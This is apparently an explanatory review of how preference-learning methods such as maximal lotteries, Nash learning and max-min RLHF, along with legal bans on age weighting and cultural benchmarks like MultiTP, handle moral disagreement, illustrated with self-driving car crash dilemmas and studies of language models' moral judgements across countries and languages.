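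The maximal lottery also changes only slightly when this population changes slightly. If the first community grows to 34% and the others shrink to 33% each, the probabilities become 34% for the child, 34% for the older person and 32% for the passenger. The pooled model, by contrast, would reproduce the first community's entire ranking. But the lottery can change abruptly in other cases. If Community A's share of its population fell from 51% to 49%, the lottery would go from always sparing the child to always sparing the older person.

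Nash learning from human feedback applies this idea to language models. The developer uses people's comparisons to train a model that predicts which of two answers they would prefer, instead of one that scores each answer separately. The language model then learns, usually by training against versions of itself, to give answers that do as well as possible against those of any competing model. Halpern and colleagues explain that adding exact copies of an answer can change a Borda winner but doesn't affect a maximal lottery. Near-copies can still affect the lottery, however similar they are to the original.

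### Should a car draw lots?

A lottery is easiest to defend for the cycle, where the three outcomes are equally well supported and two-thirds of people would prefer one particular alternative to any fixed choice the car makes. In Communities A and B, following a randomly chosen voter would make the car spare the older person in 45% of crashes, even though a majority would spare the child each time. A defender of this policy has to argue that a large minority should sometimes get its way, since the two options are not tied.

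Feffer and colleagues report several objections to random dictatorship from other scholars. Allan Gibbard said it leaves too much to chance, and it also ignores everybody except the person drawn. Richard Zeckhauser questioned whether one person's preferences should settle major social decisions. Conitzer and others added that people may trust their colleagues' judgement more than a stranger's.

Harsanyi's assumptions imply that drawing lots can never be better than the best available outcome. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that this overlooks fairness. If two people have equal claims to something only one can have, tossing a coin seems fairer than giving it to one of them outright, although the expected total is the same. On this view, giving both the child and the older person a chance of survival has some value of its own.

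When the draw takes place also matters. If the manufacturer draws one voter and installs that person's values in every car, the cars behave predictably, but one person sets the policy for everybody. If each car draws a voter at the moment of the crash, each community's values decide a proportionate share of crashes over the long run, but two identical crashes can end differently. The only explanation anyone could give a bereaved family would be the result of the draw, and an investigator could check the probabilities only by testing the software many times. These problems are much smaller for a chatbot, which already varies its answers and whose users can ask again.

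A value function also doesn't specify a lottery. If it gives all three outcomes in the cycle the same value, a car that always spares the child maximises it just as well as one that draws lots. If the values differ, the car should always choose the outcome with the highest value. To make the car randomise fairly, the designer has to specify the probabilities separately. A designer can therefore have a defensible policy for the cycle without a coherent value function that explains it.

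### How much average value a method can lose

Suppose a developer accepts average value as the goal and accepts a common scale from 0 to 1. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how far a training method can fall short when it learns only from comparisons. Their measure is distortion:

distortion = best achievable average value / average value the method achieves

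Distortion measures the worst result over all possible populations, with unlimited data. A distortion of 2 means that some population would get only half the value it could have had. Each person chooses according to their own Bradley–Terry model, in which a number β multiplies the differences in value. The larger β is, the more reliably people choose what they value more.

If each person answers one question, no method can guarantee a distortion below

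(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

Nash learning achieves this limit. The table shows what the formula implies for three values of β.

| β | Chance of choosing an outcome worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest possible worst-case distortion | Share of the best average value that a method can guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 92% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 39% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 20% |

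The guarantee gets worse as people choose more reliably, because their mistakes are evidence of how strong their preferences are. People make more mistakes when they care less about the difference between the options. When they hardly ever make mistakes, a mild preference and a strong one lead to the same choice.

The worst-case distortion of pooled training is at least about β for large β, roughly twice that of Nash learning, and it grows no faster than β². These bounds apply when there is no limit on how much training can change the model's behaviour. Developers usually keep the trained model close to the original, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Under this limit, Nash learning keeps the same guarantee relative to the best policy that stays equally close to the original, but the distortion of pooled training can grow exponentially with β. It may even have no upper bound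 if the two answers in each comparison are not drawn independently.

These are worst cases, and Gölz and colleagues do not claim that typical populations come close to them. The results are still a reason to prefer Nash learning for a developer who cares about average value, but not for one who wants to protect minorities, because a policy can achieve a high average while one group does very badly.

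*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the guarantee to many groups at once, including overlapping ones. Its method can give users different answers depending on which groups they belong to. In an experiment with people's ratings of four coffees, the method learned from one simulated comparison per person. The average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. This means that the best single policy for that group would have given it 8% more value than the new method did, and 28% more than Nash learning did. A chatbot can give different users different answers, but a car that meets members of both communities on the same street has to make one decision for all of them.

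### Putting the worst-off group first

A developer who has to use one policy for everybody can instead aim to make the least satisfied group as satisfied as possible. Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, apply this max-min principle to language models. As *MPO* (2025), a later work on mixing preferences, describes the method, the developer first trains several reward models that capture different preferences. The language model then learns to maximise whichever of these rewards is lowest:

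choose the policy that maximises the minimum of (reward for group 1, reward for group 2, …)

Suppose Communities A and B each give 1 to the outcome they rank first, 0.5 to the second and 0 to the third. Always sparing the child gives Community A 1 and Community B 0, while always sparing the older person gives Community A 0.5 and Community B 1. If the car has to make the same choice every time, max-min selects sparing the older person. If the car may choose at random, sparing the child in one-third of crashes and the older person in two-thirds raises the lower score from 0.5 to 0.67, which is the average for both communities.

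Max-min also requires comparing the strength of different communities' values. If we double all of Community B's values, the max-min policy spares the child 60% of the time instead of 33%, because Community B now appears easier to satisfy. Under average value, the same change would give Community B more influence. A community that wanted to manipulate the system would therefore overstate its values under average value and understate them under max-min.

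The max-min principle also ignores group size. A community with 1% of the population has the same claim as one with 99%, so the results depend heavily on which groups the developer recognises. If the developer treats two communities as one, max-min protects their average and can leave the worse-off community unprotected.

Chakraborty and colleagues prove an impossibility result for training with a single reward when preferences are diverse. They also tested max-min training on a small language model, GPT-2, with sentiment and conciseness as the competing goals, and on a larger model, Tulu2-7B. Sentiment and conciseness are easier to reconcile than the values of Communities A and B, because a reply can be both cheerful and short. When a car can spare only one person, max-min can divide the losses between the communities, but it cannot find an outcome that both rank first.

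## Deciding which learned preferences the system may act on

Averaging, Borda and max-min all count every preference in the data, including some that it would be illegal to act on. A measured preference shows what respondents chose, but it doesn't establish whether a car may act on it. Lawmakers have partly settled that question, and philosophers still dispute it.

### What lawmakers have ruled out

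The German Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), which the federal transport minister appointed, wrote the first official guidance on these dilemmas. Its rule 7 puts human life before animal life. Rule 9 prohibits distinguishing between people by personal features. A summary by iMOVE Australia, a transport research centre, lists these features as age, gender, and physical or mental constitution.

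Rule 7 agrees with one of the strongest preferences in the Moral Machine, but rule 9 contradicts another, the preference for sparing the young. Awad and colleagues read rule 9 as leaving open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many.

In TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, Christoph Lütge, a member of the commission, distinguishes reducing casualties from choosing victims. He says nobody may decide to kill identifiable people, such as the passengers on a particular plane, whereas someone who programs cars to reduce casualties in general does not know who the victims will be and does not classify them beforehand. Lütge adds that severity matters as well as numbers, so a car should graze several people rather than kill one. A value function learned from the Moral Machine cannot take severity into account, because everybody in its dilemmas is either killed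 or spared.

Germany put the ban on personal distinctions into law in 2021. The government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2021), requires every autonomous vehicle to have an accident-avoidance system. If the car cannot avoid endangering one life or another, the system may apply "keine weitere Gewichtung anhand persönlicher Merkmale" (no further weighting on the basis of personal characteristics). The explanatory memorandum gives age, sex, and physical or mental constitution as examples, and bases the clause on the constitutional guarantees of human dignity and the right to life. The bill became law almost unchanged, according to Kirchmair's *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (2023).

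The drafters chose a general rule because they thought any list of specific dilemmas would be incomplete. Kirchmair objects that the rule leaves too many dilemmas unregulated, and argues that the law, rather than private companies or individuals, should settle them. On this view, the state's duty to protect life strongly supports minimising harm, possibly even by weighing lives against each other. A learned value function scores every possible case, so if the law doesn't settle a dilemma, a manufacturer could settle it with survey data.

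The European Union adopted a similar ban in its 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles. The original text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, prohibits any weighting by personal characteristics when a risk to human life is unavoidable. It also prohibits the car from putting the lives of people inside it ahead of those outside. A third provision calls for manufacturers to consider the vulnerability of road users. Vulnerability could be hard to separate from age. Treating pedestrians as more vulnerable than people in cars is not a problem, but treating frail pedestrians as more vulnerable than fit ones would often mean treating older people differently.

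China's Ministry of Science and Technology issued ethical guidelines for automated driving in July 2025. They give priority to human life inside and outside the vehicle and call for systems to minimise harm when an accident is unavoidable (Li, 2025, *New guidelines pave the way for ethical automated driving*). Gong Ke, a member of a national AI ethics subcommittee, said the technology must fully consider the public's values (Wang, 2025, *Navigating Ethical Course of Driving Automation*). That principle could conflict with a ban on distinctions by age wherever the public favours the young.

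### Making a learned value function obey

Deleting age from the data before fitting the value function may not be enough to enforce a ban on using age. If people's choices depended on age, the model can recover much of the effect from other features.

Suppose that respondents care only about age and spare the younger of two people 75% of the time. Half of the older people in the dilemmas use a walking stick, and none of the younger people do. If the model leaves out age, the best fit gives a walking stick a weight of −1.10, because people with sticks lose 75% of their comparisons. Respondents did not care about sticks, but the model penalises anyone who uses one, including a young person with a broken leg.

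A better method is to include age while fitting, so that the weight on age captures its effect, and then set that weight to zero before the car makes any decisions. In the example, including age makes the fitted weight on a stick zero as well.

| Invented dilemma (chance of sparing the first person) | Respondents | Model fitted without age | Model fitted with age, then age set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
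| Younger person, or older person with a stick | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| Younger person, or older person without a stick | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| Older person without a stick, or older person with one | 50% | 75% | 50% |

The third dilemma, which was not in the training data, shows that deleting age can create a new kind of discrimination, here between two older people. The better method also has a drawback, because researchers must record the feature that the car may not use.

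Testers have to examine a large neural network's decisions because it has no single weight on age that they could set to zero. They can change only the ages of the people in a dilemma and check that the decision stays the same. They can also train a second model to predict age from the remaining inputs. If its predictions are accurate, some of those inputs could stand in for age, and the testers can vary them one at a time.

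Unequal outcomes alone would not prove that the car uses age. If older people tend to walk alone and children in groups, a car that saves the larger group will spare children more often than older people. A ban on weighting people by age does not clearly cover this case, so a regulator would have to decide whether to allow the disparity.

Rule 7 needs a different kind of constraint. If a person has a weight of 1.0 and a pet has a weight of 0.3, four pets outweigh one person. In the Moral Machine, where groups have at most five members, a designer could prevent this by making a person's weight more than five times a pet's, but real streets have no such limit on group size. It is safer for the car to first discard any option that kills a person to save an animal, then use the value function to compare the rest.

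These constraints rule out acting on much of what the Moral Machine measured. The German ban clearly covers three of its nine factors: age, gender and fitness. It probably also covers social status, because the examples in the memorandum are not a complete list. Rule 7 settles the choice between humans and pets. The remaining factors are the number of people, whether pedestrians are crossing legally, whether to spare passengers or pedestrians, and whether to swerve.

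The ban gives Communities A and B a common rule by excluding age, which they disagree about most, though their values still differ as much as before. The car must treat the child and the older person alike, as pedestrians. If the two appear equally often, 77.5% of choices favour a pedestrian over a passenger, because everyone spares the older person over the passenger and 55% spare the child over the passenger. The car can therefore put pedestrians first, which the EU rules also allow. If it has to choose between the child and the older person, it needs a tie-breaker unrelated to age, such as staying on course.

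### From what people prefer to what a car should do

A legal ban does not show that the preference for the young is wrong, and laws can change. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2019) makes a more general objection to acting on surveys. It points out that "values" can mean what people find desirable, which researchers can observe, or valid ethical principles, which they cannot. An argument that starts only from observations cannot validly conclude what anyone ought to do. For example, the fact that few people are honest does not imply that dishonesty is ethical. Philosophers call this mistake the naturalistic fallacy.

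A designer could make the argument valid by adding the premise that machines ought to follow the values people actually have. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker reject that premise because most people cheat a little and some societies have accepted slavery. The designer could instead remove bad behaviour from the training data. But deciding what counts as bad requires ethical principles, which the designer then has to state and defend.

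They apply this to the Moral Machine by considering a culture that places less value on members of an ethnic minority. A car that learned the culture's values accurately would learn this bias. The website's dilemmas leave out ethnicity, so the problem does not arise in its data, but leaving ethnicity out was itself an ethical choice. They think the values learned from this data are neither an accurate record of the culture nor ethically justified.

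The same objection applies to combining surveys with legal constraints. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker criticise an earlier proposal to let a machine learn from observation within limits set by ethical rules, because the norms it learns inside those limits still rest on observation alone. If a car ignores age, as the law requires, but uses a survey to decide how much weight to give jaywalking, the designer still has to explain why respondents' attitudes to jaywalkers should affect who dies.

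Observation is still useful in their proposal. Independently justified principles determine what has to be true for an action to be ethical, and observation establishes whether it is true. One of their cases is a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians. It behaved well because the pedestrians did, and it might have learned to jostle if it had been trained on a crowded New York street. If the designer starts from a principle such as not obstructing other people, the wheelchair has a good reason to keep right when pedestrians do, but the fact that some of them jostle is not a good reason for it to jostle too.

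The weakness of this approach is that people also disagree about the principles. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker use three: an action must maximise utility, respect autonomy, and be done for reasons that everybody could act on. A utilitarian might accept only the utility principle and argue that sparing a child saves more years of life. Someone who believes that every life has equal worth would reply that the years a person has left are irrelevant. Ethicists cannot easily settle the matter by authority because, as Kim and colleagues note, experts notoriously disagree and their intuitions differ little from other people's.

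Awad and colleagues offer a practical reason to consider public opinion anyway. Even if ethicists agreed on a rule, they argue, the ethicists' work would be useless if citizens rejected the rule and refused to use self-driving cars. If these cars are safer than human drivers, a rule that keeps people from using them would lead to more deaths. This argument avoids the naturalistic fallacy because it includes a moral premise, that fewer deaths are better, and uses public opinion only to predict what people will do.

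For the same reason, the argument supports following a preference only as far as doing so affects adoption, which the Moral Machine did not measure. Awad and colleagues predict a strong backlash the first time a car sacrifices children, which is plausible but untested. Bigman and Gray's results suggest that a policy of favoring children might also provoke a backlash, since most of their respondents chose equal treatment when it was an option. People may react differently to reading about a rule beforehand than to seeing a photograph of a child killed in a crash.

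Another defence is that if there is no principle people generally agree on, letting the people affected decide may be fairest. This is a strong argument for democratic decisions, but the Moral Machine was not a vote. Its participants were self-selected, they did not know that their answers might set a policy, and nobody had to defend an answer to those who would bear the risk. The German parliament's decision has a better claim to democratic authority than the survey, although a parliament can also ignore a minority.

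Awad and colleagues claim less for their data than critics sometimes suggest. They call the preferences for sparing humans, more lives and the young "building blocks" for a discussion, and say that policymakers may ultimately reject them. They say that policymakers need not let cars favour children, women, athletes or executives, and that public preferences should not necessarily be the main basis for policy. They also admit that their dilemmas rest on the unrealistic assumption that the car can determine everyone's age and fate with certainty.

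Their bolder conclusion presents machine ethics as a chance for a community to decide what is right and wrong and then have machines "unerringly follow these moral preferences". This comes close to treating whatever a community prefers as morally right, a step that Kim, Donaldson and Hooker reject.

### Giving each country its own values

Since preferences vary between countries, a manufacturer could fit a value function for each country and have each car use the local one. Awad and colleagues do not recommend this, but they say manufacturers and policymakers should at least be aware of the preferences in the countries for which they design. The EU already requires automated vehicles to obey the traffic rules of the country where they operate.

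A car using the values of the invented Country X spares one child over two older people, while a car using Country Y's values does the opposite. An older couple crossing from Country Y into Country X would lose protection because of values they may never have had a say in. Visitors also have to accept foreign speed limits, but those protect everyone on the road in the same way, while this rule protects some people at the expense of others.

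If the car instead used the values of its passengers' home country, the couple's chances would depend on who was in the car. Two cars on the same street could follow opposite rules, and pedestrians couldn't tell which rule each car followed. The local function is more predictable, and local authorities can be held responsible for it.

An imported car raises practical problems. Its software must detect which country it is in and switch values at the border, and a car exported second-hand must not keep its old values. Also, only 130 of the 233 countries and territories in the Moral Machine had enough respondents for a separate analysis. For the other 103, a manufacturer would have to use values from a neighbouring country, a cluster of countries or the world average, which defeats the purpose of the proposal.

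The proposal also does little for minorities within a country. If Communities A and B live in the same country, the country's value function still has to combine their preferences, with the problems that averaging causes. Local values are usually defended on the grounds that outsiders should respect a culture's own views, but this does not explain why a minority inside the country should accept the majority's views about whose life matters more. Awad and colleagues describe differences between individuals as theoretically important but not essential for policymakers. They base this judgement on group averages, which can hide a minority that strongly disagrees.

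Preferences about status and sex are even harder to defend. Across 98 countries, Awad and colleagues found that respondents in more economically unequal countries had a stronger preference for sparing people of higher status, with a correlation of 0.41. The effect ranges from roughly 0.2 to 0.5 across countries, which means that respondents spare the higher-status person about 60% of the time at the low end and 75% at the high end. Cars that followed these preferences would favour the rich most in the countries where inequality is already greatest.

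Similarly, the preference for sparing women was weaker where women have worse prospects of health and survival, a measure that partly reflects sex-selective abortion and the killing of baby girls. The correlation is only 0.29, so there are many exceptions. Still, cars that followed local preferences would tend to protect women less in places where their lives are already valued less.

The people harmed by such a preference belong to the culture too, and the survey does not show that they accept it. This weakens the relativist objection that banning the preference imposes foreign values. A more moderate version of the proposal sets common limits and lets countries differ within them. For example, cars everywhere would ignore age, sex and status, while each country would decide how much it matters that a pedestrian crossed on a red light. Even that variation needs a defence, since tolerance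 of jaywalking may reflect people's beliefs rather than their values.

### What people would want on reflection

Another proposal is to learn what people would want if they thought more carefully, because their present choices may rest on ignorance or prejudice. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, developed it in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) as a goal for a future AI far more powerful than a car's software. The AI would work out what humanity would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. It would act only where these wishes converge.

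Yudkowsky illustrates the idea with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. Fred asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so someone who knows this helps him by giving him box B. Correcting a moral view is harder, because the helper has to predict how Fred would change if he learned more, heard new arguments and became more like the person he hopes to be. Yudkowsky proposes that the AI track how far each prediction departs from a person's present views, how uncertain the prediction is and how much the person's wishes contradict each other.

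Applying the method to Communities A and B would mean working out whether members of each would still rank the child as they do now if they understood the other's reasons. If they would all come to ignore age, the system could adopt that rule with a better justification than a survey provides. If they would still disagree, the system should not impose either view. Yudkowsky also wanted the method to require less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about.

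Holding back works when a system can leave things as they are. A car with failed brakes does not have that option, because staying on course also kills someone. Its designer would still need a default for cases where people would disagree even after reflection, and coherent extrapolated volition does not provide one.

Nobody can observe a reflected wish. To predict one, the AI needs assumptions about which changes of mind count as improvements, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that it cannot get these from behaviour alone. The order in which people hear arguments might also affect what they conclude. Even if everyone reached the same conclusion, a critic could ask whether it was right. A defender could reply that it is unclear what better standard there is than the conclusion people reach once they have all the facts and have considered every argument.

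### Whether reflection narrows disagreement

Experiments with real people cannot reproduce Yudkowsky's ideal conditions, but they give some evidence about whether thinking and talking bring people's views closer together. In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (2021), Fishkin, Siu and colleagues report on more than 500 American voters who spent a long weekend discussing five political issues in moderated small groups, with balanced briefing materials. Compared with a control group, Republicans and Democrats moved considerably closer to each other on many of the most divisive proposals.

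Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie found the opposite in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007). Residents of liberal Boulder and the more conservative Colorado Springs met in separate groups to discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. Each city's groups became more extreme, and the gap between the cities widened. Much of the contrast with Fishkin's result is probably due to who was in the groups, since the Colorado participants heard mainly from people who already agreed with them. Two cultures that deliberate separately might therefore come to disagree more.

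An experiment on age comes closer to the car's dilemma. In *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias in resource allocation during the COVID-19 crisis*, Huang, Bernhard and colleagues (2021) asked people whether a scarce ventilator should go to a younger patient. When the researchers first asked participants to imagine not knowing whether they were the younger or the older patient, support for saving the younger one rose, and older participants went from opposing this to favoring it.

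This kind of reflection narrowed a disagreement, and it moved people toward the preference that German law forbids. But someone who imagines they could be either patient has a selfish reason to favour the one with more years to gain, whereas someone who reflects on equal dignity may reach the opposite conclusion. The designer's choice of exercise could therefore determine what people appear to want on reflection.

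Long training in ethics does not produce agreement either. In a 2020 survey of academic philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers, roughly a third favoured each of the main families of ethical theory: consequentialism, which judges actions by their results; deontology, by duties and rights; and virtue ethics, by the character they express. But philosophers who disagree about theory may still agree about many cases, and they have not reflected under anything like ideal conditions. None of these studies brought together people from cultures that differ in how strongly they favour the young, so we don't know whether those cultures would converge.

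## Testing a trained language model against several populations

A trained system may act on different preferences from those its designer decided to allow. Language models are an extreme case, because they will choose whom a car should spare even if nobody meant to teach them about crashes. Researchers can find out whose judgements a model reproduces by giving it the Moral Machine's dilemmas, estimating its preferences as they would for human respondents, and measuring how much they differ from each country's.

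### Scoring a model as a respondent

In *The moral machine experiment on large language models* (2024), Kazuhiro Takemoto gave the dilemmas to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. The models broadly shared people's preferences for saving humans over pets and more lives over fewer, but their preferences tended to be stronger. All four models are now several generations old.

Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) turned the approach into a benchmark, MultiTP, which presents the dilemmas in 107 languages. They compared 19 language models with people's preferences in each country and found that a model's agreement with people varied with the language of the prompt. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) describes the agreement as weak for most of the models.

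Each MultiTP dilemma tests one of six features (species, number of lives, age, social status, fitness or gender) and matches the two groups on everything else. The model has to answer A or B, and Dao-Sy and colleagues measure the probability it gives to each letter. The model's sparing rate for age is its average probability of sparing the younger group across all the age dilemmas. A sparing rate of 75% corresponds to an average marginal component effect of 0.50.

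The model and the country each have six sparing rates, and the misalignment score is the distance between them:

misalignment = √( (model's rate for age − country's rate for age)² + the same for the other five features )

A score of 0 is a perfect match. Other scores can be misleading, as an invented country and two invented models show.

| Side spared | Invented country | Model that always sides with the majority | Model that tosses a coin |
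|---|---|---|---|
| People over pets | 80% | 100% | 50% |
| Larger group | 75% | 100% | 50% |
| Younger group | 75% | 100% | 50% |
| Higher status | 65% | 100% | 50% |
| Fitter group | 60% | 100% | 50% |
| Women over men | 55% | 100% | 50% |
| Misalignment score | | 0.81 | 0.50 |

The first model favors the same side as most people in the country on every feature, but it scores worse than the second, which has no preferences, because it chooses with certainty where people are split. A fairly low score can therefore mean that a model shares a country's preferences, or only that its own preferences are weak.

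A model can also score well while being falsely certain. Suppose that in every age dilemma, 75% of a country's people would spare the younger group. A model that is certain about sparing the younger group in three-quarters of these dilemmas, and the older group in the rest, would have the right average but misjudge how divided people are in every dilemma.

### Moving a model toward a country without retraining it

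Training a model separately for each country takes data that many countries don't have. Dao-Sy and colleagues tried to move a model's answers toward a country's preferences without changing the model or showing it how people there answered the Moral Machine's dilemmas. They used the World Values Survey to write four personas per country, which are short descriptions that tell the model whom to answer as. Three represent age groups (under 36, 36 to 55, and over 55), and the fourth represents the whole population. Each persona is written in the country's language and describes ten attitudes, such as religiosity, trust in strangers and tolerance of contested moral acts.

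The method then works in five steps:

1. Give the model a dilemma without a persona and under each of the four personas. Ask each time with the options in both orders, average the two results, and record how strongly the model favours one option. This number plays the same role as the difference in value, d, in the Bradley–Terry model.
2. Average the four personas' numbers, and move the model's own answer most of the way toward that average.
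3. Search at random near the average for a further adjustment that suits the personas better. A loss to any persona counts 2.25 times as much as an equal gain.
4. Run the search twice, and shrink the adjustment if the two runs disagree.
5. After 50 dilemmas from the same country, start pulling each new answer toward a running average of the earlier ones. By the 310th and last dilemma, the running average makes up 93% of the answer.

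Steps 3 and 4 reflect the idea that personas who disagree are a less reliable guide. Dao-Sy and colleagues derive how much of the move toward the personas' average a system should make, assuming that each persona equals the country's true preference plus independent random error:

best fraction = s² / (s² + v/n)

Here s is the shift that would take the model to the country's true preference, v is the variance of the personas' errors, and n is the number of personas. If s is 1 and there are four personas, the best fraction is 80% when the variance is 1 and 50% when it is 4. Nobody knows s in advance, so the method uses the agreement between the two searches instead. It keeps e^(−g²/0.04) of the adjustment, where g is the gap between the two results. With a gap of 0.1 it keeps 78%, and with a gap of 0.3 it keeps 11%.

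The researchers tested seven open-weight models on 310 dilemmas for each of 20 countries, including Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Germany, Iran and Vietnam. Lower scores are better. The last column shows a much simpler change, discussed below.

| Model | Unmodified | With the persona method | Countries where the score improved | Unmodified, with softened answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.849 | 0.668 | 20 of 20 | 0.720 |
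| Magistral-Small (24B) | 0.403 | 0.350 | 16 of 20 | 0.363 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0.454 | 0.346 | 18 of 20 | 0.381 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.575 | 0.466 | 20 of 20 | 0.426 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.453 | 0.362 | 17 of 20 | 0.359 |
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8B) | 0.638 | 0.571 | 17 of 20 | 0.520 |
| Gemma-4-E2B (2B) | 0.495 | 0.478 | 14 of 20 | 0.425 |

The method reduced misalignment by 10% to 24% on six of the models and by 3% on the smallest. On Phi-4, describing the country's values in the prompt barely changed the misalignment score, from 0.454 to 0.452. Asking the model to answer as six demographic personas and averaging the answers lowered it to 0.364, most of the way to the full method's 0.346.

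### Where the persona method fell short

The method improved the overall scores of the two models that the researchers examined most closely, but it made both worse at reproducing preferences about the young and the old. The error for age grew from 11.8 to 13.3 percentage points on Qwen2.5-7B and from 15.5 to 24.6 on Qwen2.5-14B. Results for some countries also got worse. For Iran, the misalignment score rose on three of the seven models.

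Llama-3.3-70B remained the furthest from people's preferences. In all 20 countries, even with the method, it spared the larger group less often than people do, by an average of 45 percentage points. Its errors had shrunk, but its six sparing rates had almost no correlation with people's, so it still did not rank the features as people do.

The adjustment in steps 3 and 4, which gives the paper its title, contributed nothing to the average score. When the researchers removed it, the scores of all seven models improved slightly, by up to 0.004. Most of the method's gain came from averaging the personas and from the running average in step 5.

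The running average is hard to defend as a way of representing a country's values because it combines all six features, so a late answer about age depends mostly on earlier answers about pets, gender, status and other features. It probably helps partly by pulling the model away from extreme answers, which improves its misalignment score.

Dao-Sy and colleagues tested how much of the gain could come from less extreme answers alone. They divided the strength of every preference in the unmodified models by eight, which turns a 99% preference into a 64% one and adds no information about any country. This beat the persona method on four of the seven models (last column of the table). The researchers chose eight by looking at the human data, so this is a diagnostic rather than a method that a developer could use. It still shows that a lower misalignment score is weak evidence that a model has learned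 anything about a culture.

The researchers ran two further tests of whether the gain was specific to each country. First, they gave the two Qwen2.5 models personas from the wrong country. The smaller model's score barely changed, going from 0.356 to 0.359 even when the personas came from the most different country available. The larger model's score rose from 0.395 to 0.416. The correct personas gave a better score in only 10 to 12 of the 20 countries. Second, they compared the models' answers for each country with the preferences of people in another country picked at random. On average, the answers were no closer to the right country's preferences than to the wrong one's.

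One reason may be that countries resemble each other more than any of these models resembles a country. Two countries whose sparing rates differ by five percentage points on every feature are only 0.12 apart, while the best average score in the table is 0.346. A model with errors that large can move closer to people in general without moving closer to Japan than to Brazil. The seven models are smaller and older than the strongest models of 2026, so the results may not apply to them.

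### Whether a language brings a culture with it

MultiTP presents dilemmas in many languages, but it is reasonable to treat a model's answers in Hindi as the views of Hindi speakers only if the model has learned something of those speakers' experience from their language. Powdthavee (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, tested one version of this idea. People who live with corrupt officials or unreliable courts may judge a bribe or tax evasion less harshly, and a model may learn to do the same from texts in their language.

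The two preregistered studies covered six leading models and nine languages, from Danish to Bengali. The models rated how acceptable various actions were. Some actions involved institutions, such as paying an official informally to get a permit, and others were private, such as deceiving a friend. If the idea is right, ratings should differ more between languages on the institutional questions, and the differences should be largest between communities whose institutions differ most. Powdthavee measured how much institutions differed with indices of corruption, the rule of law and press freedom.

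The first study, with 48,128 ratings, supported none of its five hypotheses. Languages did not differ significantly more on institutional questions than on others (p = 0.594). Differences in judgement correlated with differences in institutions at 0.38, but with nine languages a correlation that large could easily arise by chance (p = 0.101), so the result is inconclusive rather than evidence of no effect. One hypothesis, about the models' reasoning, went untested because the people or systems classifying the reasoning did not agree well enough.

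Powdthavee suspected that explicit wording made the model's answers more alike across languages. If a question mentions a bribe to an official, safety training may lead the model to give the same disapproving answer in every language. The second study therefore added versions that described similar situations without naming the institutional problem. Answers to these ambiguous questions differed more between languages than answers to private ones did (p = 0.007). The study's main prediction was that they would also differ more than answers to the explicit versions, but this difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.086).

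The link with real institutions was also weak, with a correlation of 0.16 (p = 0.206) for ambiguous questions across all nine languages. An association appeared after Powdthavee left out Chinese, but that analysis was exploratory, and removing one language out of nine can change a result considerably. The proposed role of safety training is also an interpretation, because comparing two wordings does not isolate its effect. For now, a designer cannot assume that prompting a model in a country's language will produce that country's moral judgements.

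Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and they may reason in a different language from the question. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, varied the two languages separately. They gave nine models everyday conflicts in English or Chinese and instructed them to reason in English or Chinese, which makes four combinations. The conflicts were 847 disputes from an English-language Reddit forum and 1,048 adapted from a Chinese dataset. For each dispute, the model had to say whether the person telling the story had acted wrongly.

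For the Reddit disputes, changing the language the models reasoned in changed the share of "acted wrongly" verdicts by 7.2 percentage points on average, while changing the language of the question changed it by 3.5 points. The changes for the Chinese dataset were almost the same, at 6.9 and 3.3 points. The models were generally more lenient in Chinese, but they gave considerations such as harm and loyalty much the same relative importance in both languages. In terms of a value function, the language mostly changed the threshold for blame and left the ranking of the weights intact.

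Those percentages describe changes in the totals, where changes in opposite directions cancel out. When Li and colleagues counted the individual verdicts that changed, the language of the question mattered about as much as the language of reasoning for the Reddit disputes, and more for four models in the Chinese dataset. A test that compares only averages can therefore miss many cases in which users get different verdicts.

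One limit of the experiment is that the model was instructed to be a native speaker of the language as well as to reason in it, so part of the effect may come from playing a role. Some models also often failed to reason in English about a Chinese story when instructed to, and the results cover only two languages and no life-and-death dilemmas. Despite these limits, the findings make a MultiTP result hard to interpret unless the researchers also report which language the model reasoned in.

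### Knowing a country's norms and sharing them

A model may know what people in a country think without using that knowledge in its own judgements. In *EvalMORAAL*, Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri (2025) tested only this knowledge. They asked 20 models, released between 2020 and 2025, to recall a country's norms on topics such as divorce or alcohol, reason about them, and rate how acceptable each behaviour is in that culture. They then compared the ratings with the World Values Survey and a Pew Research Center survey.

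Claude 3 Opus, one of the best models, had a correlation of 0.90 with the World Values Survey. The average across models was 0.82 for Western regions but only 0.61 for the others. Because the correlation covers many countries and topics at once, a model can score well by predicting that people nearly everywhere condemn some actions more than others, even if it predicts poorly how countries differ on any one action.

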